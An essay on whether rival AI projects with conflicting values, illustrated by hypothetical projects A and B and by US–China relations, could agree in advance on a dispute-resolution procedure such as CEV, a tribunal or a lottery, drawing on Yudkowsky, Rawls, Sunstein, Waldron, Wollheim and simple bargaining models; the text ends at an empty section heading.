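# Whether international AI projects with conflicting values can agree on a procedure for settling their disputes and accept its outcome

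## What it means to agree on a procedure but not on values

An AI project is an organised effort to build advanced AI, run by a company, a state or several states. Projects in different countries disagree about what their systems should do and whom they should serve, and some of these disagreements rest on moral and political convictions that neither side expects to give up. One proposal is for the projects to keep their convictions but agree in advance on a procedure for settling such disputes, such as a vote or a court, and accept the outcome even when it goes against them.

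*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states should cooperate rather than race to build human-level AI. It lists minimal shared standards for alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the values people intend, among the things states could work out together. Those standards might cover what the AI should value or only the process, which people may be able to agree on even if they will never agree on the values.

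### Facts, interests and values

Many disputes between AI projects have nothing to do with values, and a method that settles one kind of dispute can be useless for another.

In a dispute over facts, two projects might disagree about whether a model is safe to release because one team's tests found that it breaks into outside computers and the other team's tests did not. Officially, at least, both sides want a true answer, and shared tests or a panel of engineers can supply one. Governments seem to find this the easiest place to start. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But even in a factual dispute, the two sides need some common definitions. American officials accuse Chinese companies of improper "distillation", which means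 training a smaller model to copy the reasoning and behaviour of a larger one, in this case without permission. China's government calls the accusations unfounded. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) points out that the two countries would first have to agree on which activities count as improper, and then on how to gather the evidence.

In a dispute over interests, by contrast, two parties prefer different distributions of a scarce resource, according to *Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, a paper in the sociology of conflict. Computing power is the obvious example. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent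 computing power. Better tests would not end that dispute, because a panel of engineers could measure how many chips each side uses but has no special standing to say how many each should have. Bargaining suits it better, since chips and revenue can be divided and a side that gets less of one thing can be compensated with another.

Partners can also disagree about values, that is, about whose moral or political ideas the system should follow. This is already a practical question. *Position* (2026), a paper on what developers should align AI to, claims that current technology is enough to train an AI to share the values of a Silicon Valley techno-optimist, a single-party state cadre or a devout religious traditionalist. Suppose two countries build a system together and must decide how it responds when a government orders it to do something to that government's own citizens that people elsewhere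 consider gravely wrong. One country wants the system to refuse, while the other wants it to obey because it considers a state's dealings with its citizens to be that state's own affair.

No safety test settles this dispute, because conflicts of this kind are partly about which facts matter and how, as *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues. Splitting the difference by giving each country its own version, one that refuses and one that obeys, also fails, because that is what the second country asked for in the first place. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different moral views could still reach a very good future together, gives a purer example of conflicting values. Two people who both care about worship but pray to different deities may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist,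 because no act of worship serves both gods.

Sociologists have long distinguished interests from values (Vilhelm Aubert's *Competition and dissensus* (1963) described two types of conflict and of conflict resolution), and some experimental evidence supports treating the two differently. In *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, Harinck and Druckman (2017) had 127 pairs of people negotiate over either resources or values, some with no help and the rest after one of three interventions. Pairs negotiating over values generally reached worse joint outcomes than pairs negotiating over resources, but they reached better ones when the intervention was to affirm the other side.

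*Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022) found that, without any intervention, people who negotiated over values thought worse of the negotiation than people who negotiated over practical benefits, even though both groups did equally well. They also had less respect for their counterpart as a person of equal worth, though that finding comes from exploratory analysis. The experiments tested individuals, who are very different from governments, but the results suggest that value disputes are not hopeless. They also suggest that a method that works well for dividing chips may leave ill will when the dispute is about right and wrong.

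Real disputes mix questions of fact with questions of value. Forethought notes that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. The projects therefore have good reason to send the factual part of a dispute to the testers first and see what disagreement is left. Forethought expects some to remain. People with different theories of a good life agree today about health, because health helps with nearly everything, but as technology improves, a life optimised for pleasure would look less and less like one optimised for satisfying preferences.

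A conflict of interests can also involve a disagreement over values. *Nature conservation versus climate protection*, a paper on environmental disputes, treats conflicts of interest as basically negotiable so long as no conflicting values underlie them. *Conflict of interest and value dissensus* proposes that a conflict intensifies when the parties explicitly base their positions on a disagreement over values. On this view, a dispute over chips would become harder to settle if one government withheld them because it objected to what the other wanted its AI to do.

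### Projects A and B

In a hypothetical example, two national projects, A and B, are building one system together. They have agreed on the engineering and the division of revenue, but not on whether the system should obey government orders. A wants it to refuse (option X), and B wants it to obey (option Y). A has the more advanced technology. Neither project represents a real country, and the example doesn't depend on which option is right.

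A and B could look for a compromise, which political theorists understand as an agreement by mutual and voluntary concession. *Compromise in Political Theory* describes one variety in which the parties keep the principles they share and leave out the controversial ones. That may settle much of what divides A and B. But one day some government will give the order, and the system will respond in some way even if A and B haven't agreed on how it should. For questions that no compromise covers, they need a resolution procedure, which is a method of settling a dispute, agreed on before the parties know the answer. It may be a vote, a court, a lottery, a bargaining rule or a computation by an AI. The best-known proposal for a computation is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligence should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had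 thought longer. Unlike a compromise, a procedure requires B to sign before it knows what it will get.

The procedure includes more than the final count. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes pluralism in an AI system's outputs from pluralism in who has authority over the framing of the problem, the categories, the evidence, the aggregation of views, and revision and appeal. If A alone writes the question, its wording may decide the vote against B. This dispute could be put to a vote as "Should the system take part in atrocities?" or as "Should a machine overrule a sovereign government?", and the two questions would get different answers.

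Suppose the procedure picks X. This is an adverse result for B, meaning that B likes it less than the outcome it argued for. B complies if it does what the result requires, whatever it thinks of the result. Here, that means running the version that refuses and not altering it. B accepts the result if it complies because it regards the result as binding, and not only because defiance would leave it worse off. While A is strong enough to punish defiance, an outsider cannot tell whether B accepts the result or merely complies. The difference shows when B grows stronger or can defy the result without being observed.

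A value dispute that a procedure has settled can easily return as a factual dispute about whether the system follows the ruling. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes three places where alignment goes wrong: whose interests count, whether the system's formal objective captures what those people want, and what they can observe and verify about the system. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others. A ruling for X settles only whose values count. Engineers still have to turn X into something a machine can optimise, and A still has to find out whether B has secretly undone the change. Even if A can see that B has, A may not be able to prove it to a court.

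How much each side will tolerate depends on its fallback, which is what it can expect to get if there is no agreed procedure or if it walks out. A's fallback is to finish a system alone and give it option X. That is attractive as long as A's lead lasts, and it gives A a reason to refuse any procedure it might lose. B's fallback is poor unless B thinks it can catch up. Forethought observes that the outcome of any bargaining process depends sensitively on the distribution of power and on what would happen without agreement. A bargaining rule that looks neutral may therefore still favor A because of its lead.

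A procedure can make the risk bearable by guaranteeing the loser a minimum, or floor. If X wins, B might still keep its share of the computing power, an assurance that nobody will use the system to overthrow its government, and the right to reopen the question in ten years. Simple majority rule has no such floor, so, as Forethought points out, a majority can ban things that a minority values highly and the majority does not especially value.

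B could reasonably accept the arrangement when it signs and then reasonably want to leave after losing. When it signs, B gets some chance of Y, a guaranteed minimum if it doesn't get Y, and an end to a race it would probably lose. Together these may well be better than its fallback. Once B knows it has lost, the chance of Y is gone, and B is choosing only between living under X and walking out. If A loses instead, it will be more tempted to walk out, because it has a better fallback. The fallbacks may also have changed since signing, with A further ahead or B caught up. Social scientists call this a commitment problem: both sides gain from a promise that one of them will later have reason to break. So even if A and B would both be wise to sign, the loser may not comply.

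### The real parties, and decisions that nobody can undo

In late 2026 the projects that could play these parts are American and Chinese. Companies build the systems, and their governments restrict or support them. According to the Hindi-language Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index counted 59 notable models from US institutions in 2025 and 35 from China, but found a gap of only 2.7 per cent in measured performance between the two countries' best models by March 2026. The US government intends to stay ahead. Bessent said in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) that the best protection against foreign AI is "for our labs to maintain their substantial lead", which is a plain statement of A's fallback. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China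 remains close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation.

The two governments also disagree about regulation. The United States opposes new rules, while China enforces strict laws on AI content and data, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which suggests that the United States is unlikely to submit to an international tribunal. Other states are in a weaker position. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes Southeast Asia as a growing focus of both powers' efforts to build AI partnerships, but states without frontier projects have little leverage and would still have to live with the outcome.

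The stakes are higher because a decision about advanced AI may be impossible to undo, whereas a party that loses an election can try again at the next one. Forethought describes a choice that leads to a nearly ideal future on one moral view but rules out a nearly ideal future on another. It also warns of early lock-in, where the decisive choices leave people unable to bring about a very good future even if they tried. If X comes up for review in ten years, B can treat its loss as temporary. If the system that carries out X is powerful enough to stop anyone from changing it, the floor alone must give B the reason to accept defeat that the hope of winning later provides in ordinary politics.

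If Anyone Builds It's *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website of a book that argues against building superintelligence, objects to dwelling on the question of values now. It argues that nobody can yet put chosen goals into a superintelligence, so whoever built one first would not get to decide what it did. (This need not contradict *Position*, which is about the AIs people can train today.) It also argues that treating superintelligence as a prize encourages a race that kills everyone, and that governments should first settle whether to rush ahead at all. This is a strong objection to letting the question of values delay an agreement not to race. It is a weaker objection to fixing a procedure in advance, since a procedure that really bound the winner would make winning less valuable. The page allows for such a procedure. It suggests the CEV of all living humans as an obvious default on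 which disagreeing parties could coordinate, though it expects endless argument over the details.

### What indirect evidence can contribute

No rival AI projects have yet used an agreed procedure to settle a dispute over values and accepted the outcome, so any claim about how such projects would behave has to be based on similar cases.

Philosophical argument can establish whether the losing party has any reason to treat a ruling as binding while it still thinks the outcome is wrong, but not whether a government would act on that reason. Formal models can show which procedures both parties would sign, and when the loser does better by complying than by walking out. They take the parties' preferences and fallback options as given, so their results are only as reliable as those inputs. Experiments can measure whether people accept losing more readily when the procedure was fair, but they test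 individuals rather than governments, and the stakes are usually small.

Unlike experiments, the record of states that lost before a tribunal involves real governments with something serious to lose, but those governments were not arguing about what a machine should value. Surveys and legal texts from different countries show how far apart the parties start and whether they at least trust the same kinds of procedure. Charters and agreements for AI show what people have been willing to propose or sign. However, people risk very little by making a proposal, and a signature is better evidence of what a party was willing to accept when it signed than of what it will do after losing a dispute.

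## The philosophical case for agreeing on a procedure first

People who disagree about what a decision should be can still agree on how to make it, as litigants and election candidates routinely do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI alignment who proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), argues that people who disagree about what a superintelligence should do could also agree on a procedure, and that they should start before anyone has built a superintelligence. He makes this argument in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital.

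### From the electron to CEV

Yudkowsky starts with a dispute over the mass of an electron. Millikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, while Nannikan believes it is a million times smaller, at 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and neither would be happy with 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams, a compromise that nobody believes. But they might both agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simpler hypotheses, and let it work out the mass. They would be agreeing on a question that a machine can answer, even though they expect different answers.

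Yudkowsky adds that agreeing on a method is easier before the AI has produced an answer, or if it never reveals one. Until they see an answer, both scientists expect the method to prove them right. Afterwards, the one who lost has a motive to find fault with the method.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is supposed to do for values what the rules of probability do for the electron. The AI would estimate what living people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and understood themselves better, and it would act only where these improved versions of people largely agreed. If nearly all of them would want protection from a machine that turns the world into paperclips but they would still differ over pizza toppings, the AI should stop the machine and not intervene over toppings.

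Yudkowsky accepts that people's improved selves might disagree, and Alice and Bob may well expect theirs to. But while nobody knows what those selves would want, Alice can give Carol, Dennis and Evelyn little reason to have the AI follow her rather than Bob. She would have to persuade them that her improved self is closer to theirs than Bob's is, and in that case they may as well ask the AI to extrapolate all of them. Yudkowsky calls this the obvious Schelling point, meaning an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Alice, Bob and Carol could agree on it now and set up checks to hold Dennis and Evelyn to it if those two later control the AI.

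Projects A and B could reason in the same way about whether their system should refuse certain government orders or obey them. If A thinks better-informed people would choose refusal and B thinks they would choose obedience, both can agree to the procedure, and each will expect to win.

The analogy with the electron, which Yudkowsky himself calls only "hopefully analogous", is weakest once the AI has reported its result. A sound calculation is evidence about electrons, so Nannikan has a reason to change his mind if the AI reports Millikan's figure. If the AI reports X, B has a reason to change its mind only if it already believes that what people would want on reflection is a guide to what is right. Yudkowsky believes this, and in the theory of ethics behind CEV, asking what is right means asking what an idealised version of oneself would want. But B might hold that a government's authority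 comes from God or from tradition, and that human reflection cannot alter it.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which introduced the idea, replies to believers of this sort that if a certain scripture really is the source of all goodness, people who knew more would recognise it, and the extrapolation would follow the scripture. On this argument, a confident believer has nothing to fear. I suspect this is more likely to persuade B to sign than to accept a loss. Forethought's essay on moral convergence suggests that many people would want only a kind of reflection that cannot lead them away from their starting beliefs, much as politicians pick advisers who already share their worldview. It also suggests that most people today would probably dismiss open-ended moral reflection as senseless, expect their own views to survive it, or find their idealised selves undesirably alien.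 Those who expect their views to survive would sign most readily and be most surprised by an adverse result.

CEV might also fail to answer the question. Yudkowsky says the AI should leave a matter alone when people's improved selves disagree about it. That works for a choice like pizza, but not for A and B, whose system has to respond when a government gives it an order.

### Giving rivals nothing to fight over

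One aim of the 2004 paper is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's first design, which Yudkowsky calls the initial dynamic. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world, and asks the reader, as a third party, whether the programmers should listen to Dennis. The reader may recommend any general policy, but Yudkowsky will delete the reader's name from the advice before looking at it, so readers can't recommend themselves. Few people would then recommend giving the world to whoever claims it.

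Yudkowsky applies the same idea to enemies. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear that their own mistakes will ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew in the same position. He would ignore them if they told him to implement the Qur'an. They need advice that could rescue someone from errors as deep as they think his are, and that he could accept because he would want them to follow it too. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate a self that knew more and had thought longer, rather than trust his present self. They would also tell him to include everyone in the world, since they could hardly expect him to include only Muslims.

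Yudkowsky sets aside the projects that simply want to take over the world and those too careless to fear their own mistakes, then asks whether the rest would have anything to fight over. He says he doesn't know, but he thinks that as long as the projects didn't know either, they could agree not to care.

The argument sets aside everyone who wants to win, which removes much of the problem. A commenter on *Superintelligence 23*, a reading-group post about CEV, argued that the rational goal is to shrink the group of people who decide until it is as small as possible while still including oneself. *CEV*, an essay that criticises the proposal on utilitarian grounds, predicts that it will almost certainly never happen because such things are decided by power politics and economics, not by moral philosophers. Alice needed to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, but a government that can finish a system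 alone doesn't need to persuade anybody. The argument is therefore strongest where the leading project still depends on other people, such as foreign chip makers or rivals who could sabotage its data centres.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it indirect normativity. The designers specify a process for finding the AI's values instead of choosing the values themselves, and the AI carries out the process. Haggstrom (2014), discussing the book, explains that Bostrom turned to indirect methods because any explicit list of values seems open to "perverse instantiation", where the AI satisfies the wording in a way that defeats the purpose. Bostrom seems most inclined to endorse CEV, though only tentatively. He also discusses telling the AI to do whatever is morally right. A party that believes in moral truths which most people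 would never come to accept should prefer that instruction to CEV, so A and B might disagree about the method before they got to X and Y.

### Agreements that need no superintelligence

Political philosophers have long asked how people with incompatible convictions can live under common rules. The American philosopher John Rawls developed the idea of an overlapping consensus, first in a 1987 article and then in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. A Catholic might support religious freedom because faith has to be voluntary, and an atheist because the state should not judge religion.

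Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that both sides keep only because neither can do better for now. His model is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims, each ready to pursue its own at the other's expense if conditions changed. He thought Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerated each other on those terms. His test of a real consensus is whether it would survive a shift in power. This is close to the distinction between acceptance and mere compliance. If B keeps an agreement only because A is stronger, B is merely complying, and the agreement is a modus vivendi.

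Rawls was writing about citizens who already shared a constitutional democracy, and he expected a consensus to grow slowly out of habits of cooperation. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he extended his theory to relations between liberal societies and what he called decent non-liberal ones. He argued that they would all accept principles that include keeping treaties, not intervening in each other's affairs and honouring human rights, which limit a government's authority at home. A and B could both sign such a list without settling their dispute, which is about where non-intervention stops and human rights begin.

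The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took a more modest approach in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges often agree on who should win a case even when they could never agree on a general theory of law, so they decide the case on narrow grounds and leave the theory out. Sunstein thinks this helps the losing side, which loses one decision but isn't officially told that its whole outlook is wrong. A and B could similarly list particular orders that their system will refuse, such as an order to help build a biological weapon, without saying why.

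Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI in *Bridging the gap* (2021). Some people who work on AI policy concentrate on present harms, and others on the long-term risks of much more powerful systems. Stix and Maas argue that the two camps could cooperate on selected policies that both favour while keeping their own outlooks. That seems right, but this case is easy because neither camp has to accept a policy it thinks gravely wrong, and neither is racing to build a weapon against the other.

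Under CEV, the parties agree on an abstract method and leave the particulars for later, whereas Sunstein has them agree on particulars without settling the theory behind them. But sooner or later some government will give an order that isn't on the list of agreed particulars, and the system will generalise from the listed cases in one direction or another. A and B left out the reasons that would determine which direction is correct. Rawls's consensus has a similar gap wherever the parties' principles don't overlap. Sunstein's and Rawls's ideas may be more useful for explaining how A and B could agree on a procedure for the remaining cases. B might back a joint tribunal because it respects the equality of states, and A because it respects the rule of law.

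### Who counts, and for how much

"Extrapolate everyone" is a less obvious choice once somebody asks how much weight each person gets. A commenter on the Arbital page grants that Alice may have no moral argument for her position, but says that she and the others can surely still argue. In the commenter's example, Alice wants equal weight for every living person, and Bob wants it for every creature an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would include every human who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would give weight to people in future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these is a strong Schelling point.

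The commenter also questions whether equal weight would keep the peace. The natural way to stop people from fighting would be to give each of them enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weight instead takes away most of the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and China about 17 per cent, so under equal weights an American-led project would give up control of the leading system in return for a small minority share.

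The commenter accepts that if a superintelligence makes everybody rich enough, the shares will hardly matter to people who just want to live happy, normal lives. But wealth won't satisfy people who care about what happens in the rest of the world, and B cares about what A's machines do to governments.

A one-line reply refers the commenter to two sections of the page, one of which defends choosing living people as the group to extrapolate. This boundary is simple and includes everyone who is now part of the political process. The dead won't object if the AI ignores them, and animals aren't sponsoring the project or threatening to withdraw support. Small children and members of uncontacted tribes can't vote on anything today, but they are included, partly because they will live in the resulting future and partly because excluding them would complicate the boundary.

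Leaving animals out at the start may also be easier to correct than including them. If animals deserve a say, people's improved selves would know enough to realise this and could arrange it. If the designers include animals from the start and that turns out to be a mistake, it may be permanent. Yudkowsky concedes that the same reasoning might seem to justify including only the people who built the AI, since their improved selves could also choose to include everybody else. He thinks it doesn't extend that far because living people can object and because a wider vote avoids a fight over who rules the world.

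This explains why equal weight per living person is easy to find, but not why Carol should settle for less than she could take. Salience works well for choosing among arrangements when everyone cares more about reaching an agreement than about which one they reach, as when two people who have lost each other both go to the station clock. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* gives the CEV of all humankind full marks as a Schelling point, yet still argues for extrapolating only a subset of people.

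Small groups and individuals have the opposite worry, that equal weight will leave them unprotected. Yudkowsky answers that CEV doesn't go by numbers alone. In the 2004 paper he suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, and that blocking something should take less agreement than bringing it about. That would give B some minimum protection, but not a firm guarantee. Before publishing the paper, Yudkowsky revised the passage to say that these rules should appear in the first design only if they didn't get in the way of a better one, and that strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the whole system.

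Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* argues, more basically, that an AI serving a group will have preferences about each member, and that the member will have no meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts those preferences. He proposes exploring designs that give each person such influence. Yudkowsky has also accepted Cederborg's objection to bargaining over the weights from a starting point where each party has a random chance of becoming dictator. The objection is that this starting point rewards anyone who wants to do harm.

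### Disagreement about the procedure itself

The dispute over weights is a special case of a problem that the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Waldron criticises Rawls for taking disagreement about religion and the good life as permanent while expecting much more agreement about justice. He argues that people also disagree about justice and about how to settle their disagreements. They can't choose a procedure by asking which one gives the right results, because they disagree about which results are right. If they need a procedure for choosing the procedure, they may need another to choose that one.

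People who disagree may still need to act together, and Waldron defends majority voting because it gives each person's opinion equal weight without anyone first deciding whose opinion is correct. This is attractive inside a country, where people mostly know who the voters are, but it is less helpful to A and B. If each project gets one vote, they tie, and if each citizen gets one, the more populous country always wins.

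Within a country, the regress of needing a procedure to choose a procedure normally ends with a constitution that people already use, even when they want to amend it. A and B share no constitution, but international law gives them a starting point, since a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. They can end the regress by finding a procedure that both will sign. But this gives each side a veto, and the side that would do better without an agreement can use its veto more freely.

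Another reply to Waldron is that people may disagree less about procedures than about outcomes, because they can't tell which procedure favours them. This is the electron argument again, and it works only if they really can't tell. If five of a tribunal's nine judges come from countries that share A's view, B will object to the tribunal because it objects to X. CEV does well by this standard because nobody can compute it today. But B would be foolish to sign without first using surveys or its best AI models to forecast the result. As those forecasts improve, the argument about procedure will become more like the argument about outcomes that it was supposed to replace.

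### Wollheim's paradox

Suppose that A and B resolve these problems, hold a vote, and X wins. B still believes that the system ought to obey governments (Y), but it also believes that the result of the vote ought to stand. So it seems to believe both that the system ought to do Y and that it ought to do X, even though the system cannot do both.

In *A Paradox in the Theory of Democracy* (1962), the British philosopher Richard Wollheim pictured democracy as a machine that takes in each citizen's choice and produces a single choice for everyone. A citizen who chose one policy but believes in following the machine's choice of another appears to hold contradictory opinions.

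In Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762), a citizen who loses a vote learns that he was mistaken about the general will. He drops his earlier opinion, so he no longer has to reconcile it with the result. CEV offers B the same resolution if B thinks that the extrapolation reveals what is right. An ordinary vote is less convincing because it reveals only what other people think.

Another suggestion, that B wanted Y only if Y won, cannot hold for every voter, because nobody could then decide how to vote until the votes had been counted.

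Wollheim's own solution distinguishes direct moral principles from oblique ones. Direct principles apply to an action because of what it is, as in "no machine should overrule a government", while oblique principles apply to it because of how it was chosen, as in "whatever the agreed procedure selects ought to be done". Wollheim held that two conflicting judgments are compatible when one follows from a direct principle and the other from an oblique one. The usual objection is that B still has to run one version of the system, and showing that B doesn't contradict itself doesn't settle which version it should run.

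Waldron's answer is more practical. He treats the two judgments as answers to different questions. B thinks Y is the best policy, but it also thinks that when people need a common policy and can't agree on the best one, they should follow the one the procedure selected. B can keep arguing for Y while it runs X, as opposition parties do after an election.

This gives B a reason to accept the result, but only up to a limit. Someone who respects elections would still refuse to help carry out a massacre that a majority had voted for. A and B may reach that limit quickly, A perhaps sooner than B. If X wins, B has to live with a machine that declines to help its government, which B may see as serious foreign interference. If Y wins, A has to help build a machine that A believes will take part in grave wrongs. Whether a party that has a reason to accept the result would actually do so depends on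 its incentives.

### Looking at the answer before acting on it

A party that fears a terrible result will want to see the result before it takes effect. Yudkowsky treats this as a dilemma on the Arbital page. Suppose the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and decided to have it run CEV instead of programming it to pursue glorious death in battle. If they look at the output first, they will see a future without glorious deaths in battle, and may be horrified enough to override it. If they refuse to look and have made a programming error, the AI turns their world into paperclips. Checking the output can catch errors, but it also tempts whoever checks to impose their own values, which CEV was meant to prevent.

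In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky illustrates the temptation to veto an outcome by imagining Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He considers it guaranteed that something about a good future would horrify people today, and asks whether the past should have a veto. But he also considers appointing a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome and return only a 1 to approve it or a 0 to veto it. In a later, stricter version, the judge might sit in a room full of explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the outcome.

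That guards against programmers adjusting the design until they like the result. Yudkowsky also warns against trying a dozen definitions of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in turn, because the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

The problem is worse for A and B than for the Greeks, because A and B would have to agree on the judge. If each side appoints a judge and either judge can stop the process, each side can veto any result it dislikes, and the procedure no longer settles anything. If they share a single judge, they will fight over the appointment. A judge may also be unable to tell whether the procedure has malfunctioned or one side has simply lost. For example, an outcome in which machines overrule governments might look to B's judge exactly like a programming error.

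Yudkowsky proposes a more elaborate check for a different fear. Suppose that 90 per cent of humanity, however much they learned, would happily endorse a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. The minority who built the AI would then have handed power to a majority whose decision they find monstrous. His remedy gives the people who contributed to the project a vote:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive, as though nobody were going to check the result.
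2. It then extrapolates the contributors alone, weighted by how much they contributed, and they approve or reject the first result. They cannot amend it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out those parts of people that, given unchecked power, would act without any concern for others.
4. The contributors vote again. If they reject this result too, the AI shuts down safely, and people either think again or follow a course that they agreed on beforehand.

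Yudkowsky thinks nobody could fairly object to the third step, because people who believe in disregarding others have no grounds to complain when others disregard them. He defends the final shutdown by arguing that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built.

For two projects, this in effect guarantees a minimum to whoever did the work. It also brings back weighting by influence, but only as a veto, which partly answers the commenter's point about researchers and investors. A would have most of the contributors' vote, B would have some, and countries without a project would have none.

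Real governments could not reproduce one detail that the scheme depends on. Before the contributors vote, the AI removes from their extrapolated minds any thought that they might do better by rejecting the first result and getting the next one, so that they judge only whether the first result is too horrible to allow. A real government would vote with its fallback in mind, and if it expected to gain from a rejection, it could always call the result horrible.

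### Where the advocates stand now

Yudkowsky has become much less hopeful about carrying out CEV. He now presents it as a target for a project's second advanced AI, after the first has done a limited task that removes the immediate danger. In a 2023 note he wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even if they had a long time to deliberate. The idea still has a political use, as something people could agree in advance to attempt later.

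The If Anyone Builds It page, from the website of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, treats CEV, like other questions of value, as a distraction for now. But it adds that if some moral disagreements would remain after any amount of learning, the AI would look for shared higher-level principles to fall back on, and would aim only to avoid catastrophe, not to solve every human problem. This is a more modest aim than that of the 2004 proposal, and perhaps easier for rivals to accept.

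In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt the premise that reflection brings people together. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Similarly, people may agree now only because they have done so little moral reflection. Even two convinced utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind should have them. A more recent Forethought essay, Stefan Torges's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), is subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." If that is true, it is awkward for CEV, which asks an AI to predict what people would want after they had grown up further together.

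MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. If most people wanted a pleasant, familiar utopia and a minority wanted to create as much wellbeing as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. They also think that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, which would help with the commitment problem. But they worry about threats. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who does. They also expect trade to fail if only a few people hold power, or if the method for making collective decisions is bad.

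So A and B still have to choose a procedure, even if they can trade. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which MacAskill co-wrote, recommends spreading power as widely as possible, but only where large-scale coordination remains possible. It warns against a world of millions of independent polities that nobody can compel to contribute to common goods. A and B also have no spare galaxy to exchange, so to get X, A will have to offer B something else that B values more than Y.

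## Models of how rivals choose a procedure

Project A can offer project B a chance of getting Y in return for X, since it has no spare galaxy to trade. Formal bargaining models show how large that chance must be for both projects to sign, and why they may fail to agree on terms even when both would gain from signing.

### Which lotteries both projects would sign

Suppose that X is worth 10 to project A and 0 to project B, and that Y is worth 0 to A and 10 to B. Without an agreement, A's fallback is worth 4 and B's is worth 1. These numbers represent the risks each project would take. A's fallback is to finish a system alone, which it values as much as a 40 per cent chance of X and a 60 per cent chance of Y. B is so far behind that it would give up its fallback for any chance of Y above 10 per cent.

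If a lottery picks X with probability p and Y otherwise, A can expect 10p, so it joins only if p is at least 0.4. B can expect 10(1 − p), which is at least 1 only if p is at most 0.9. The same reasoning applies to a tribunal whose ruling is uncertain. If both projects think it is 60 per cent likely to rule for X, then before the ruling it is worth as much to them as a lottery with p at 0.6.

A fair coin, with p at 0.5, falls inside the range, but a rule that weights the projects by population may fall outside it. If A's country has a fifth of the two countries' people, a lottery weighted by population sets p at 0.2. A would then expect 2, less than the 4 it can get alone, so it would stay out. A plain majority vote of the same people would be even worse for A, because it would always be outvoted. The dispute over weights in CEV has the same structure.

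The range also depends on the fallbacks. Some lottery suits both projects as long as the two fallbacks add up to no more than 10. If A's lead grew until its fallback was worth 9.5, no lottery would suit both. Overconfidence can also rule out every lottery. If A thinks it would get 7 from a race and B thinks it would get 4, A wants p to be at least 0.7 and B wants it to be at most 0.6, although a race could hardly give them a total of 11.

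Guaranteeing the loser a minimum payoff widens the range of p at which both projects will join. Suppose the loser receives concessions worth 2 and the winner's payoff is unchanged. A will then join for any p above 0.25, and B will join whatever p is, because even certain defeat would leave it better off than its fallback.

If p is between 0.4 and 0.9, both projects would rather sign than not, but A wants a higher p and B a lower one. They now disagree about p instead of X and Y. This is some progress, because p can take any value in that range, whereas a system that receives an order must either obey it or refuse. But the model assumes that each project is willing to gamble at all. If A thinks it is wrong at any odds to help build a machine that obeys such orders, then the values 4 and 10 don't represent A's preferences correctly, and A won't want the lottery.

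### Competing standards of fairness

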